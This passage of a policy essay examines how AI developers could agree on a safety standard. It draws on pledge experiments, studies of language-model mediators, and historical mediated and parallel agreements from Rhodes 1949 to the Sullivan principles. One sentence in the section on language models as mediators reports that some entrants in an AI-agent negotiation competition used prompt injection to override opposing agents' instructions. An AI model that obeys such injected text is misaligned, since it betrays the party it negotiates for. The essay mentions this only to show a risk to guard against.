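Nobody knows what level of capability makes an AI model too dangerous to release, and the uncertainty is probably much wider than 10 per cent. On this evidence, developers' separate promises to stay below that level would be unreliable. A standard could require something precise, such as three weeks of testing, but the danger threshold would remain uncertain, and a company that stopped after two weeks might suffer no consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties where there is no clear natural one, and cite the Montreal Protocol,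 the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out.

### One minimum or separate pledges

The students in these games promised individual amounts, much as companies do in parallel undertakings. They might have made stronger promises if asked to propose a minimum for everyone. For example, if four companies share the benefits of safety work, each dollar that one of them spends might be worth $0.40 to every company. A company that raises only its own pledge by a dollar then loses $0.60. Raising a minimum that applies to all four by a dollar costs the company $1 but brings it $1.60. A company can therefore favor a high common minimum even if it would pledge little on its own.

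*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment comparing three kinds of negotiation: individual commitments, as in the Paris climate agreement; complex common commitments, as in the Kyoto Protocol; and a single minimum commitment that is the same for everyone. According to a follow-up, *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, four people in unequal positions negotiated over a computer network about how much each would contribute to a common good, and the instructions never mentioned climate change. Negotiating a uniform minimum was substantially more effective than either alternative.

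A mediator could apply this by asking each developer what minimum it would accept if all its main rivals had to meet it too. The answers might be more ambitious than separate promises. But the players in the experiment had a binding contract, which removed the problem of cheating. A uniform minimum also works less well if one company's tolerance is far below the others'. In the earlier example of three developers, C would refuse more than three weeks of testing even if A and B accepted the same rule.

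### Language models as mediators

Some of a mediator's work is reading objections and redrafting a text, which language models can do quickly and cheaply. The best-known test is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted several statements, predicted which one the group would like best, collected written criticism and produced a revised version. This closely resembles mediation with a single negotiating text.

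Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the result does not show that the machine could replace an experienced negotiator. Participants also gave up nothing by agreeing to a statement. A developer might approve of a machine's wording and still refuse to delay a profitable model.

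Later work has studied more realistic disputes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), whose title gives its main conclusion, recruited 164 people in the United States to play sellers in a quarrel over a purchase, and another 50 to act as mediators. The base payment was $3.50. Mediators were told to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if they became hostile, misunderstood each other or reached a deadlock. Calming an angry seller may be easier than reconciling companies, because companies may understand each other well and still want different rules.

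*CC-Mediation* (2026) tests whether models can mediate between people from different cultures. It uses scripted dialogues, such as a disagreement between an American and a Mongolian student about a gift for a friend. It inserts a mediator's remark where the conflict appears, so the conversation that follows can be compared with the original. Researchers can test the timing and wording of a remark many times this way, but scripted characters cannot leave, withhold facts or ask who built the mediator.

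Companies could also let AI agents bargain for them. In 2025 Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents got better outcomes overall, though dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, text designed to override the other agent's instructions. Developers that used agents to negotiate a standard would therefore have to protect their confidential limits from the other side's agents as well as from leaks.

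Choosing the model would be a problem because the companies that build the strongest language models would also be the ones that need the mediator. OpenAI, for example, might reasonably doubt that a draft by Anthropic's Claude was neutral. Preliminary results from an experiment with human mediators suggest that mediation helps only people who trust the mediator. An open model that every company could inspect might be more acceptable, although its maker could also be a competitor.

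### From students to companies

The experimental results match theory most closely on incentives. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment changed their behaviour almost exactly where the model predicted, and weak players in Casella and colleagues' experiment were more honest when their messages were confidential. Talk alone achieved little when players could gain by cheating. In another experiment, a repeated game with errors, announcing intentions increased cooperation when cooperation was very profitable but otherwise reduced it.

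Theory does worse at predicting how much people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg's model predicted no contributions when the threshold was very uncertain, but the students still contributed about half as much as when they knew the threshold. The number of players also matters more than the incentives alone would suggest. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation fell in larger groups, even though they kept the main payoffs constant so that cooperation required the same patience. A rule that OpenAI and Anthropic could sustain between themselves might therefore fail with five companies, even if each had the same reasons to comply.

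The small stakes in these experiments make their results difficult to apply to developers. Henry (2000), in *Perceptions of Cooperation in a Longitudinal Social Dilemma*, observed that most studies of communication in social dilemmas relied on trivial incentives. A student can be generous with €5 without having to answer to shareholders, as a company would. Companies would also calculate more carefully, which could make some results worse. In the mediation experiment with equal numbers of strong and weak players, strong players accepted nearly 60 per cent of even splits, although according to the theory they should have refused all of them once others were lying. Well-advised companies might refuse more often and reach fewer agreements than the students did.

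Anonymity probably has the opposite effect. When the computer kept changing their partners, the students could not punish a particular person in a later round, and nobody outside the laboratory learned who had broken a pledge. Developers know one another and compete with the same rivals at every release, while customers, employees and governments watch them. Breaking a promise could therefore harm a developer more than it harmed a student, if somebody noticed.

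## Agreements between states reached through an intermediary

Governments that refuse to deal with each other have often reached agreements through an intermediary. These agreements differ most in what made each side comply. The 1949 armistice agreements negotiated at Rhodes relied on little more than a supervised ceasefire line, while the 1981 agreement between Iran and the United States relied on billions of dollars held in a foreign bank.

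### Rhodes, 1949

Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria fought the new state of Israel in 1948 and did not recognise it, so talking openly with its government would have conceded one of the points in dispute. In January 1949, Israeli and Egyptian delegations instead went to the Greek island of Rhodes, where Ralph Bunche, the United Nations' acting mediator, ran the negotiations.

In *Cablegram dated 12 January 1949 from the Acting Mediator*, Bunche (1949) told the Security Council that he had met the Israeli and Egyptian delegations separately to discuss procedure and the agenda, and had set their first joint meeting for the next afternoon. Within a week he and his staff had written a draft armistice. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Draft of Armistice Pact Submitted by U.N. Mediator to Israel and Egypt* (1949) reports that he gave it to both delegations for comment and met the head of each in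 turn. This was close to what was later called a single negotiating text.

An Israeli interviewed by PBS recalled that Bunche spoke to the Israelis with feeling about the Jewish tragedy, and that they knew he was expressing sympathy for Arab nationalism to the Arabs. If Kydd's analysis of mediators is right, such expressions of sympathy could not have persuaded either side of much, since each knew the other was hearing something similar. Bunche's separate meetings and his drafting probably mattered more.

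Egypt signed on 24 February, six weeks after the first joint meeting. Lebanon followed in March, Jordan in April and Syria in July, but Iraq, which had also fought, refused to sign, as Slovaronline's *Armistice Agreements* records. The Israelis settled much of the armistice with Jordan in secret meetings with its king rather than through Bunche.

Each agreement set up a commission with equal numbers of members from the two sides and a UN chairman, who had the deciding vote on complaints. The commissions could find a party in breach but could not punish it. Raids and reprisals were common, and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, but the armistice lines remained the effective borders until the war of June 1967. The peace talks that were supposed to follow never produced a treaty.

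Historians disagree about how much credit Bunche deserves for the 1949 armistice agreements. Waage (2011), in *The Winner Takes All*, stresses Israel's victory in the war. *Ralph Bunche and the 1949 armistice agreements revisited* (2020) argues that he ran the talks objectively and prevented a new round of fighting, which Israel would also have won. The two views are compatible, because a mediator can spare the weaker side a worse defeat and still produce terms that favour the stronger one.

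### Camp David, 1978

Egypt and Israel could talk directly by 1978, because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had visited Jerusalem the year before, but he and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, talked badly. US President Jimmy Carter invited both to his retreat at Camp David on 5 September. Within a couple of days they were arguing heatedly and were no longer on speaking terms, according to DocsTeach's *Handwritten Working Notes of President Carter*. Carter then took proposals to each leader separately.

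The American team wrote the text. The Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace* includes a draft dated 9 September by Harold Saunders, the State Department official responsible for the region. The draft served as the single negotiating text. Neither side had to accept anything while the Americans revised it, so criticizing it did not count as a concession. Carter did much of the detailed work with one legal expert from each delegation.

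Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who took part in the drafting according to LitCharts' *Getting to Yes*, later counted about 23 drafts in 13 days. The number depends on what counts as a draft, because the Americans were revising two documents, one on the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and one on a wider peace.

Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces a version of the Sinai document that Carter drafted, with his deletions, and many of the changes were small. Carter moved the earliest date for a partial Israeli withdrawal from six months after a peace treaty to three. He left the exact line of withdrawal for the parties to agree later. He also crossed out a mention of diplomatic, economic and cultural relations, but the text that Begin and Sadat signed on 17 September included those words.

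The Americans kept some disputes out of the text, including Jerusalem, which they dealt with in separate letters. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the last day describes a tense meeting over the American letter. Carter believed that Begin had promised to build no new settlements during talks on Palestinian self-government, but Begin said he had agreed only to a three-month freeze. A draft that both sides have criticised line by line leaves less room for such misunderstandings than a promise made in conversation.

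Turning the Sinai framework into a treaty took another six months and a trip by Carter to Egypt and Israel. The treaty divided Israel's withdrawal into stages and limited the forces each side could keep near the border. The United States gave both countries large amounts of aid and helped set up an international observer force, which included American troops. The treaty had held for nearly 40 years when Schaefer studied the negotiations in *Push and Pull*.

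The framework on the West Bank and Gaza was much less successful. It depended on Palestinians and Jordan, who had not been at Camp David, and the talks on self-government lapsed in the early 1980s. The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40* therefore describes the result as a limited peace between Egypt and Israel.

Carter's mediation may also get too much credit for the part that worked. Beardsley's study of why mediation happens, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), argues that Egypt and Israel had learned how damaging war was, that Sadat's visit to Jerusalem had already made peace possible, and that neither leader wanted to alienate the United States by letting the talks fail. On this view, mediation took place because the two sides were ready for peace.

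### The Algiers Accords, 1981

Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran still held 52 Americans a year later. Its leaders would not negotiate directly with the US government. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets, which Iran badly needed after Iraq invaded it in September 1980.

Iran and the United States asked Algeria to act as an intermediary. Algeria's diplomats found out what each government was willing to promise and wrote the result as a statement by their own government. The Government of Algeria's *General Declaration* (1981) announces that, "on the basis of formal adherences" from the two countries, they have made a set of "interdependent commitments". Each side bound itself through Algeria without signing a treaty with the other. This is probably the clearest example of enemies making parallel commitments.

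The exchange used escrow, so neither side had to act first and trust the other to follow. On 20 January 1981, according to a 1986 award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the United States had Iranian assets transferred to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The account held almost $8 billion, which the central bank could release once Algeria certified that the 52 Americans had left Iran. If they did not leave, the money would go back.

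Only about $2.9 billion went directly to Iran. Most of the rest repaid or secured Iran's debts to banks. The accords also moved Americans' legal claims against Iran from US courts to a tribunal in The Hague with nine arbitrators, three chosen by each government and three neutral. Up to $1 billion of the remaining Iranian assets went into a security account to ensure that successful claimants were paid, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. According to the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1981), the two governments chose the Dutch central bank to manage the bank that held the account.

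The Americans left Iran that same day, and the tribunal later awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. Iran let the security account fall below the minimum in 1992, after most of the awards had been paid, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran was in breach. Even so, the two governments, which had no diplomatic relations, kept arguing their remaining claims before the tribunal for more than 40 years.

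In the declaration published by the Government of Algeria, the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily". No deposit secured this pledge, and Iran has repeatedly accused the United States of breaking it. Its wording is vague enough to dispute, and no bank could tell from a certificate whether the United States had complied.

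### The Black Sea grain deal, 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports and left millions of tonnes of grain in storage. Ukraine would not sign an agreement with Russia. On 22 July, each country instead signed a separate agreement with Türkiye and the United Nations, as Euromaidan Press' *Agreement to export Ukrainian grain, unblock ports signed in Istanbul* (2022) reported. The separation was mostly formal, since the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* names Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye as the parties and sets out what they agree to do.

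Russia wanted to be sure that ships would not bring in weapons, and Ukraine feared that Russia would use the shipping route to attack its ports. The agreement therefore banned attacks on the ships and port facilities involved, kept military vessels and aircraft at a distance, and required every merchant ship to stop for inspection near Istanbul. A coordination centre there, staffed by the three governments and the UN, approved the schedule. It opened on 27 July, according to a letter from the Joint Coordination Centre (2022).

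Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials boarded the first ship together in early August, as Transport and Logistics ME's *Inspection of First Vessel under Black Sea Grain Initiative Completed* reports. The ship was carrying more than 26,000 tonnes of food. Inspecting the crew and cargo took about three hours, according to the Joint Coordination Centre, because the inspectors had a simple question to answer and could look inside the hold.

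Nobody guaranteed the Black Sea grain deal. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing, and the deal survived because both sides still wanted it. It renewed automatically every 120 days unless a party gave notice to end or change it. Russia used this clause to renegotiate. It suspended its participation for a few days in October 2022 after an attack on its fleet, agreed to another 120 days in November, and then accepted only 60 days in March and another 60 in May. It complained that the UN had not delivered on a parallel agreement to help Russian food and fertiliser exports. On 17 July 2023, after 360 days, Russia let the deal lapse.

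By then ships had carried almost 33 million tonnes of food out of Ukraine. Monthly exports peaked at 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 and had fallen to 1.3 million by May 2023. Ukraine and its allies accused Russia of deliberately slowing the inspections. Since every inspection needed a Russian official, the verification system also gave Russia a way to restrict the trade without formally leaving the deal.

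### The Law of the Sea, 1973 to 1982

The states at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea were willing to meet, but there were about 150 of them, and they had to agree on fishing, navigation, pollution and mining all at once. By the end of their long session in 1974, they had a catalogue of competing proposals and no common draft.

In 1975 the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea asked the chairmen of its three main committees to draft a single text for negotiation. Each consulted widely and wrote his part of the Informal Single Negotiating Text, which no state had approved and any state could criticise. Because the text was informal, a government could discuss a clause without implying that it accepted it. A delegation that disliked a clause now had to find support for changing it, where before it could simply defend its own proposal.

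A revised version followed in 1976 and a combined one in 1977, with several more revisions before the final convention. The conference tried not to vote until it had exhausted every chance of consensus. States could therefore trade across subjects, for example by accepting a clause on straits in return for one on fishing.

The chairmen's power to revise the draft soon caused a dispute. In 1977 the chairman responsible for seabed mining, Paul Engo of Cameroon, changed provisions that delegates had negotiated at length, and the United States called the result unacceptable. The next year the conference decided that no chairman could revise the text on his own initiative unless the change had widespread and substantial support. A mediator who controls the draft can break a deadlock, but the parties may stop accepting the draft as common ground if the mediator appears to favour one side.

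Outside evidence helped states negotiate mining fees. India had proposed that companies pay $60 million for each site before starting work, and the United States opposed any initial fee. A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how a mine would fare under different terms. From the results, India's supporters learned that such a large early payment could make mining almost impossible, and the Americans learned that companies could afford to pay something. Both sides could question the model's assumptions, so neither had to take a mediator's word.

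The UN Conference on the Law of the Sea adopted its convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect and reached that number only in November 1993, with nearly all of them from developing countries. It was due to take effect a year later, but most of the countries able to mine the seabed had not joined. Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, and most industrial states then joined.

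The convention has been in force since November 1994 and now has about 170 parties. The United States follows much of it in practice but never ratified it, and in April 2025 moved to license seabed mining outside the convention's system. The United States thus won changes to the text but remained free to ignore the part it disliked.

### Do mediated settlements last?

Political scientists have compared hundreds of disputes to see whether mediation makes agreements last longer, because five cases are too few to tell. About half of all wars between states and a third of international crises since the First World War have involved a mediator.

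*Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helps the parties reach a settlement but can leave them with a less durable one. A mediator may use aid or threats to make a deal attractive, but the reasons for keeping the deal weaken as the mediator loses interest and the parties' demands change. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise the pattern as a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years and a higher risk later. They also cite a 1999 study by Suzanne Werner that found no effect of mediation on how long peace lasts.

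The mediator's style seems to affect the outcome. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues distinguished mediators who only help the parties communicate, those who also propose terms, and those who use rewards and threats. They found that rewards and threats had the strongest effect on reaching a formal agreement, while help with communication did the most for lasting reductions in tension.

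Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reanalysed the published evidence and reached almost the opposite conclusion about durability. Crises in which mediators used rewards and threats stayed settled more often than unmediated ones, although the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Lighter mediation had no clear relationship with stability.

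Much of this disagreement concerns what to measure. One can ask how likely a settlement that has survived so far is to fail in the next year, or what share of all settlements is still standing. Suppose that unmediated settlements fail at a steady 10 per cent a year. Mediated ones fail at 2 per cent a year for five years, while the mediator is paying attention, and at 15 per cent a year after that. These invented numbers give the following result:

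| Years after the settlement | Mediated settlements still standing | Unmediated settlements still standing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 21% |

From the sixth year on, mediated settlements are more likely to fail in a given year than unmediated ones, but a larger share of them survive to ten years because so few fail early. In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepts that the share surviving is more useful for judging policy and that lighter mediation does less for stability than he had reported. He maintains that yearly risks are needed to test his theory and that almost all his original findings hold. For an AI standard meant to cover only the next few generations of models, the first five years would matter much more than the fifteenth.

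A harder problem is that mediators do not take cases at random. Suppose that, without a mediator, 60 per cent of easy disputes and 20 per cent of hard ones settle permanently, and that mediation raises both rates by ten percentage points. If mediators take 80 hard disputes and 20 easy ones, 38 of the 100 will settle. If the unmediated disputes are 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones, 52 of the 100 will settle. A simple comparison would make mediation look harmful, even though it helped with both kinds of dispute. If the two mixes were swapped, the same comparison would exaggerate the effect of mediation more than threefold.

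Researchers have found signs of both kinds of selection. *Overcoming Obstacles to Peace*, which covers more than 1,400 settlements, concludes that mediated agreements are generally more likely to be short-lived partly because mediators get the hard cases. Beardsley's study of why mediation happens found that parties tend to accept a mediator when success already looks likely, or when they want to stall for time. After adjusting for selection, he found that mediation does help, but such adjustments depend on correctly modelling why the parties chose it. *Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner 2022), a review of research on ending wars, concludes that a causal effect of mediation has been hard to establish.

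The evidence for outside help after an agreement is signed looks stronger, at least in civil wars. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter (2002) found that negotiations almost always succeeded if a third party helped to implement the settlement and almost always failed if none did. Guarantors choose their cases too, so part of this difference may arise because they avoid hopeless ones. But the finding fits the theory that agreeing on terms is not enough when each side would be vulnerable if the other cheated.

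A guarantor that fails to deliver can leave the parties worse off than before. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) describes how outside pressure and the promise of a peacekeeping force produced the 1993 Arusha Accords for Rwanda. The force arrived late and weaker than expected, and the extremist militias that the mediators had left out of the talks then committed genocide. Mediation went better in Aceh, Indonesia. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari could not reward or punish either side, but the 2004 tsunami and the army's gains had already given both reason to settle.

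### What carries over to companies

Developers could copy the Algerian declaration almost directly by having an intermediary publish their conditional promises together. This would not change what they had agreed, just as signing separately did not split the Black Sea deal into two unrelated agreements. This matters because companies are subject to antitrust law in a way that states are not.

The single-text method is also easy to apply to AI developers, and the Law of the Sea conference may be a better model for them than Camp David. Several developers with different business models would want to trade across subjects, for example by accepting longer tests in return for lighter reporting. Begin and Sadat could also commit their countries in person, while a company's negotiator might need the approval of a board and of investors. But the process may be too slow, since the conference took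 seven years to get from its first single text to a convention, and developers replace their leading models within months.

Escrow is harder to arrange. A developer would have to hand over money it still controlled, whereas Iran had already lost access to the money that was moved to London. The condition for releasing the money would also have to be easy to certify. Algeria only had to confirm that 52 people had left Iran. A trustee could similarly confirm that a company had published a test report by a certain date, but whether the company had tested a model carefully would be open to argument, like the American pledge not to intervene. Companies have one advantage, because an ordinary court can enforce a contract against them, whereas Iran and the United States had to create a tribunal.

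Joint inspection would work badly for AI developers because an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's models could learn a great deal, whereas a Russian official who searched a grain ship learned little of value about Ukraine. Developers would need independent inspectors, which would also prevent one company from slowing its rivals' releases by delaying inspections. Inspections would take much longer than the three hours needed for a ship, since dangerous capabilities are harder to find than weapons in a hold.

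Developers also have no obvious equivalent of the United States at Camp David, which could pay both sides for decades. A government could favour companies that kept a safety standard, for instance when awarding contracts, but a new administration might drop the policy. If Beardsley is right, a standard that companies accepted mainly under such pressure would weaken soon afterwards. Renewal dates could make a standard easier to join, but as Russia showed, each one gives the least willing party another chance to demand concessions.

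All five of these negotiations produced an agreement, so they make mediation look more reliable than it is. In April 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, flew between London and Buenos Aires to try to prevent a war over the Falkland Islands. The United States was a powerful ally of Britain and had good relations with Argentina, and Haig gave both governments draft terms. They could not agree on who should govern the islands, and fighting began within weeks.

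## Parallel steps by states and firms without a joint agreement

Some rivals have accepted limits without using a mediator or signing anything together. The nuclear superpowers twice announced restraint separately and waited for each other to respond. Governments, armed groups and companies have also separately adopted the same written rules, sometimes by making identical promises to an outside body. These arrangements were easier to start than a treaty, but they often didn't settle who would notice a breach or what would happen next.

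### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958, days after completing its largest series of nuclear tests to date, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. Neither country stopped at once, and the Soviet Union began testing again that autumn. But the announcement put the US government under heavy political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether countries could detect one another's tests.

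The scientists reported that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day President Dwight Eisenhower promised to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to carry out more tests before treaty talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook. None of the three then tested for almost three years.

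From the end of 1959, the nuclear test moratorium rested only on separate statements. The United States considered itself free to test but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would not resume testing unless the West did. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in 1960.

Meanwhile, the treaty talks stalled over inspections. American officials wanted to visit sites to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. After the moratorium ended, he suggested two or three inspections a year and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but they still could not agree.

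On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. According to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961), Khrushchev had vowed for months not to do this. Other countries detected the tests immediately but had missed the preparations. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded more than 50 bombs, including the most powerful ever tested. The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September and did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring.

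The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962, after a pause in testing. Together with Britain, they had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. A developer could similarly exploit a pause in training by keeping its chips, data and staff ready while its rivals moved theirs to other work. Inspectors would therefore have to look for preparations as well as training.

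Later moratoria have lasted much longer. Russia declared one in 1991, the United States stopped testing in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996 (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). All four also signed a treaty banning all tests, but it has never entered into force. By then, the older nuclear powers had data from hundreds of tests and could replace some new ones with computer simulations, while a worldwide monitoring network was making explosions harder to hide. Stopping therefore meant giving up less than it had in 1958, and cheating was riskier. Suspicion remains, however. In February 2026, two senior US officials said that China had conducted a nuclear test (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

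### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched ones, such as nuclear artillery shells, and remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar cuts. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

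Bush's speech resembled the opening move in Osgood's scheme of announced concessions. He promised to carry out the cuts whatever the Soviet Union did, and invited it to take similar steps. He could promise this because both governments already wanted the cuts. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and an armed movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons. A treaty would have taken too long. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine kept their promises to send the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992.

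Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical nuclear weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. The United States had nearly 5,000 of these weapons overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It completed its withdrawals in 1992 and, in 2003, finished destroying the weapons it had promised to eliminate.

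Nobody can confirm how many tactical nuclear weapons Russia removed, because neither side had to publish its starting number or admit inspectors. Russia says it cut them by 75 per cent. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so that cut could be anywhere from 9,000 to more than 16,000 weapons.

The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised when both said they would put some weapons in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the bases where ships and missiles were ready for use, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including those at naval bases. A promise by developers to keep a dangerous model in "secure storage" could cause the same dispute unless they specified who could use the model and how quickly.

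In 2004 Russia said it had almost finished its cuts, but six months later it said it no longer considered itself bound by them. Sokov and Potter think it probably completed them anyway, two or three years afterwards. In 2018 Russia described the initiatives as still fully relevant, but in 2020 the United States concluded that Russia's ground forces still had nuclear warheads Russia had promised to eliminate. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives two 2026 estimates of Russia's nonstrategic arsenal, one of up to 2,000 warheads and one of 1,477.

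Gorbachev had proposed turning the initiatives into a verifiable treaty, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. The United States and Russia faced a similar choice after New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, but Russia's spokesman found an informal extension hard to imagine. Liang and colleagues report that a US official said he knew of no agreement to hold back.

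### One export rule in many national laws

The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. They had negotiated its text directly for several years but signed no treaty. Each government adopted the same guidelines as its own policy and enforces them through its own export laws.

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines, governments should refuse almost all sales of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more room for judgement on less sensitive equipment. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that another supplier does not unknowingly sell to the same customer. AI developers could similarly warn one another about customers who try to build weapons with their models.

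The Missile Technology Control Regime has no inspectors or common penalties. In 1990 the United States passed its own law imposing sanctions on foreign companies that trade in restricted missile technology. American pressure and the difficulty of buying parts helped persuade Argentina to give up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s. The regime has grown to 35 countries, partly because membership makes it easier to trade in space technology.

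Suppliers outside the regime have limited its success. North Korea sold missiles to Iran and Syria, among others. China promised to observe the guidelines after the United States imposed sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan. It applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, have never admitted it. A group of AI developers would face the same choice with a holdout whose record they distrusted. Letting it join might weaken the rule, but keeping it out would leave it free to supply what the others refused to.

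Each member also interprets the guidelines for itself. In 2020, after failing to win agreement on a change, the United States announced that it would apply the more lenient rules to large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour. This gave American exporters more freedom without changing the common text. A developer could likewise remain a signatory to a testing standard while deciding that a profitable model fell into a less restricted category.

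### A promise from groups that cannot join a treaty

Only states can join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although rebel groups lay them too. Governments are often unwilling to sign anything with these groups for fear of giving them recognition. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, avoids this problem with its Deed of Commitment, a standard text that bans the mines completely. A group's leaders and Geneva Call sign the deed, and the government of the Canton of Geneva keeps it. More than 50 armed groups have signed without their opponents having to sign with them.

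Signatories agree to report on their compliance and let Geneva Call inspect. Geneva Call compares their reports with information from local organisations and other observers, and can send a mission to investigate serious allegations. It cannot punish a group, but it can publish what it finds. Publication matters most to groups that want foreign governments to take them seriously. Such groups may also be the most willing to sign, so their good behaviour may not be due to the deed.

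Monitoring works best when the results can be counted. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed the deed in 2005 and destroyed more than 20,000 mines in stages between 2006 and 2019. Establishing who laid a mine in a war zone is much harder. Turkey accuses the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, of laying banned mines after it signed in 2006. The PKK says it uses only devices that its fighters set off themselves, which the deed permits. Investigators may also need permission from a government that does not want them to meet its enemy.

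A promise made to Geneva Call can also influence the signer's opponent. The main rebel movement in southern Sudan signed one in 2001, and Sudan's government ratified the mine treaty in 2003. Geneva Call partly credits the rebels' promise for the ratification, although peace talks were also under way.

Geneva Call's deed offers developers a way to follow the same standard without joining the same organisation. A developer that refused to join a body founded by its rivals could file the same promise with an independent body. Like Geneva Call, that body would sometimes struggle to establish who was responsible, for example when a harmful output could have come from several companies' models.

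### Grading companies in South Africa

American companies in South Africa followed an outside standard under much stronger commercial pressure. In March 1977, Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia and a director of General Motors, announced six principles that 12 companies had accepted. The companies promised to desegregate their workplaces, treat and pay employees equally, train more black workers and promote them into management, and improve employees' lives outside work. Ford and General Motors, direct competitors, both signed. By the mid-1980s, more than 125 companies had signed.

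Each company reported its progress every year to the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which published a grade. The top grade meant a company was making good progress, the middle one that it was making progress, and the lowest that it needed to become more active. The companies supplied much of the information themselves, though accountants checked some of the figures.

Shareholders, universities and churches were pressing companies to leave South Africa, and signing Sullivan's principles gave a company an argument for staying. In 1982 Connecticut passed a law that linked the state's investments to companies' grades. Sullivan could not fine a company, but it could lose investors by refusing to sign or by doing badly. In 1986 Congress required most American employers in South Africa to follow a similar code.

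The principles changed some workplaces, but American companies employed only about 1 per cent of South Africa's black workers. A company could earn the top grade while black South Africans still could not vote and the government decided where they could live. In 1984 Sullivan extended the principles to require companies to oppose apartheid laws, and the next year he gave the South African government two years to end apartheid. It did not, and in June 1987 he declared that the principles had failed to end apartheid. He called on American companies to leave the country within nine months, but the grading programme continued without him.

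Companies had done much of what Sullivan asked, but this was not enough because the grades measured what a company did for its own workers, while the harm that concerned him came from apartheid. AI developers could likewise earn high marks for testing and reporting while racing each other as fast as before. An intermediary that graded them would need to decide at the start what evidence would show that the standard itself was inadequate.

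### The nuclear operators' institute

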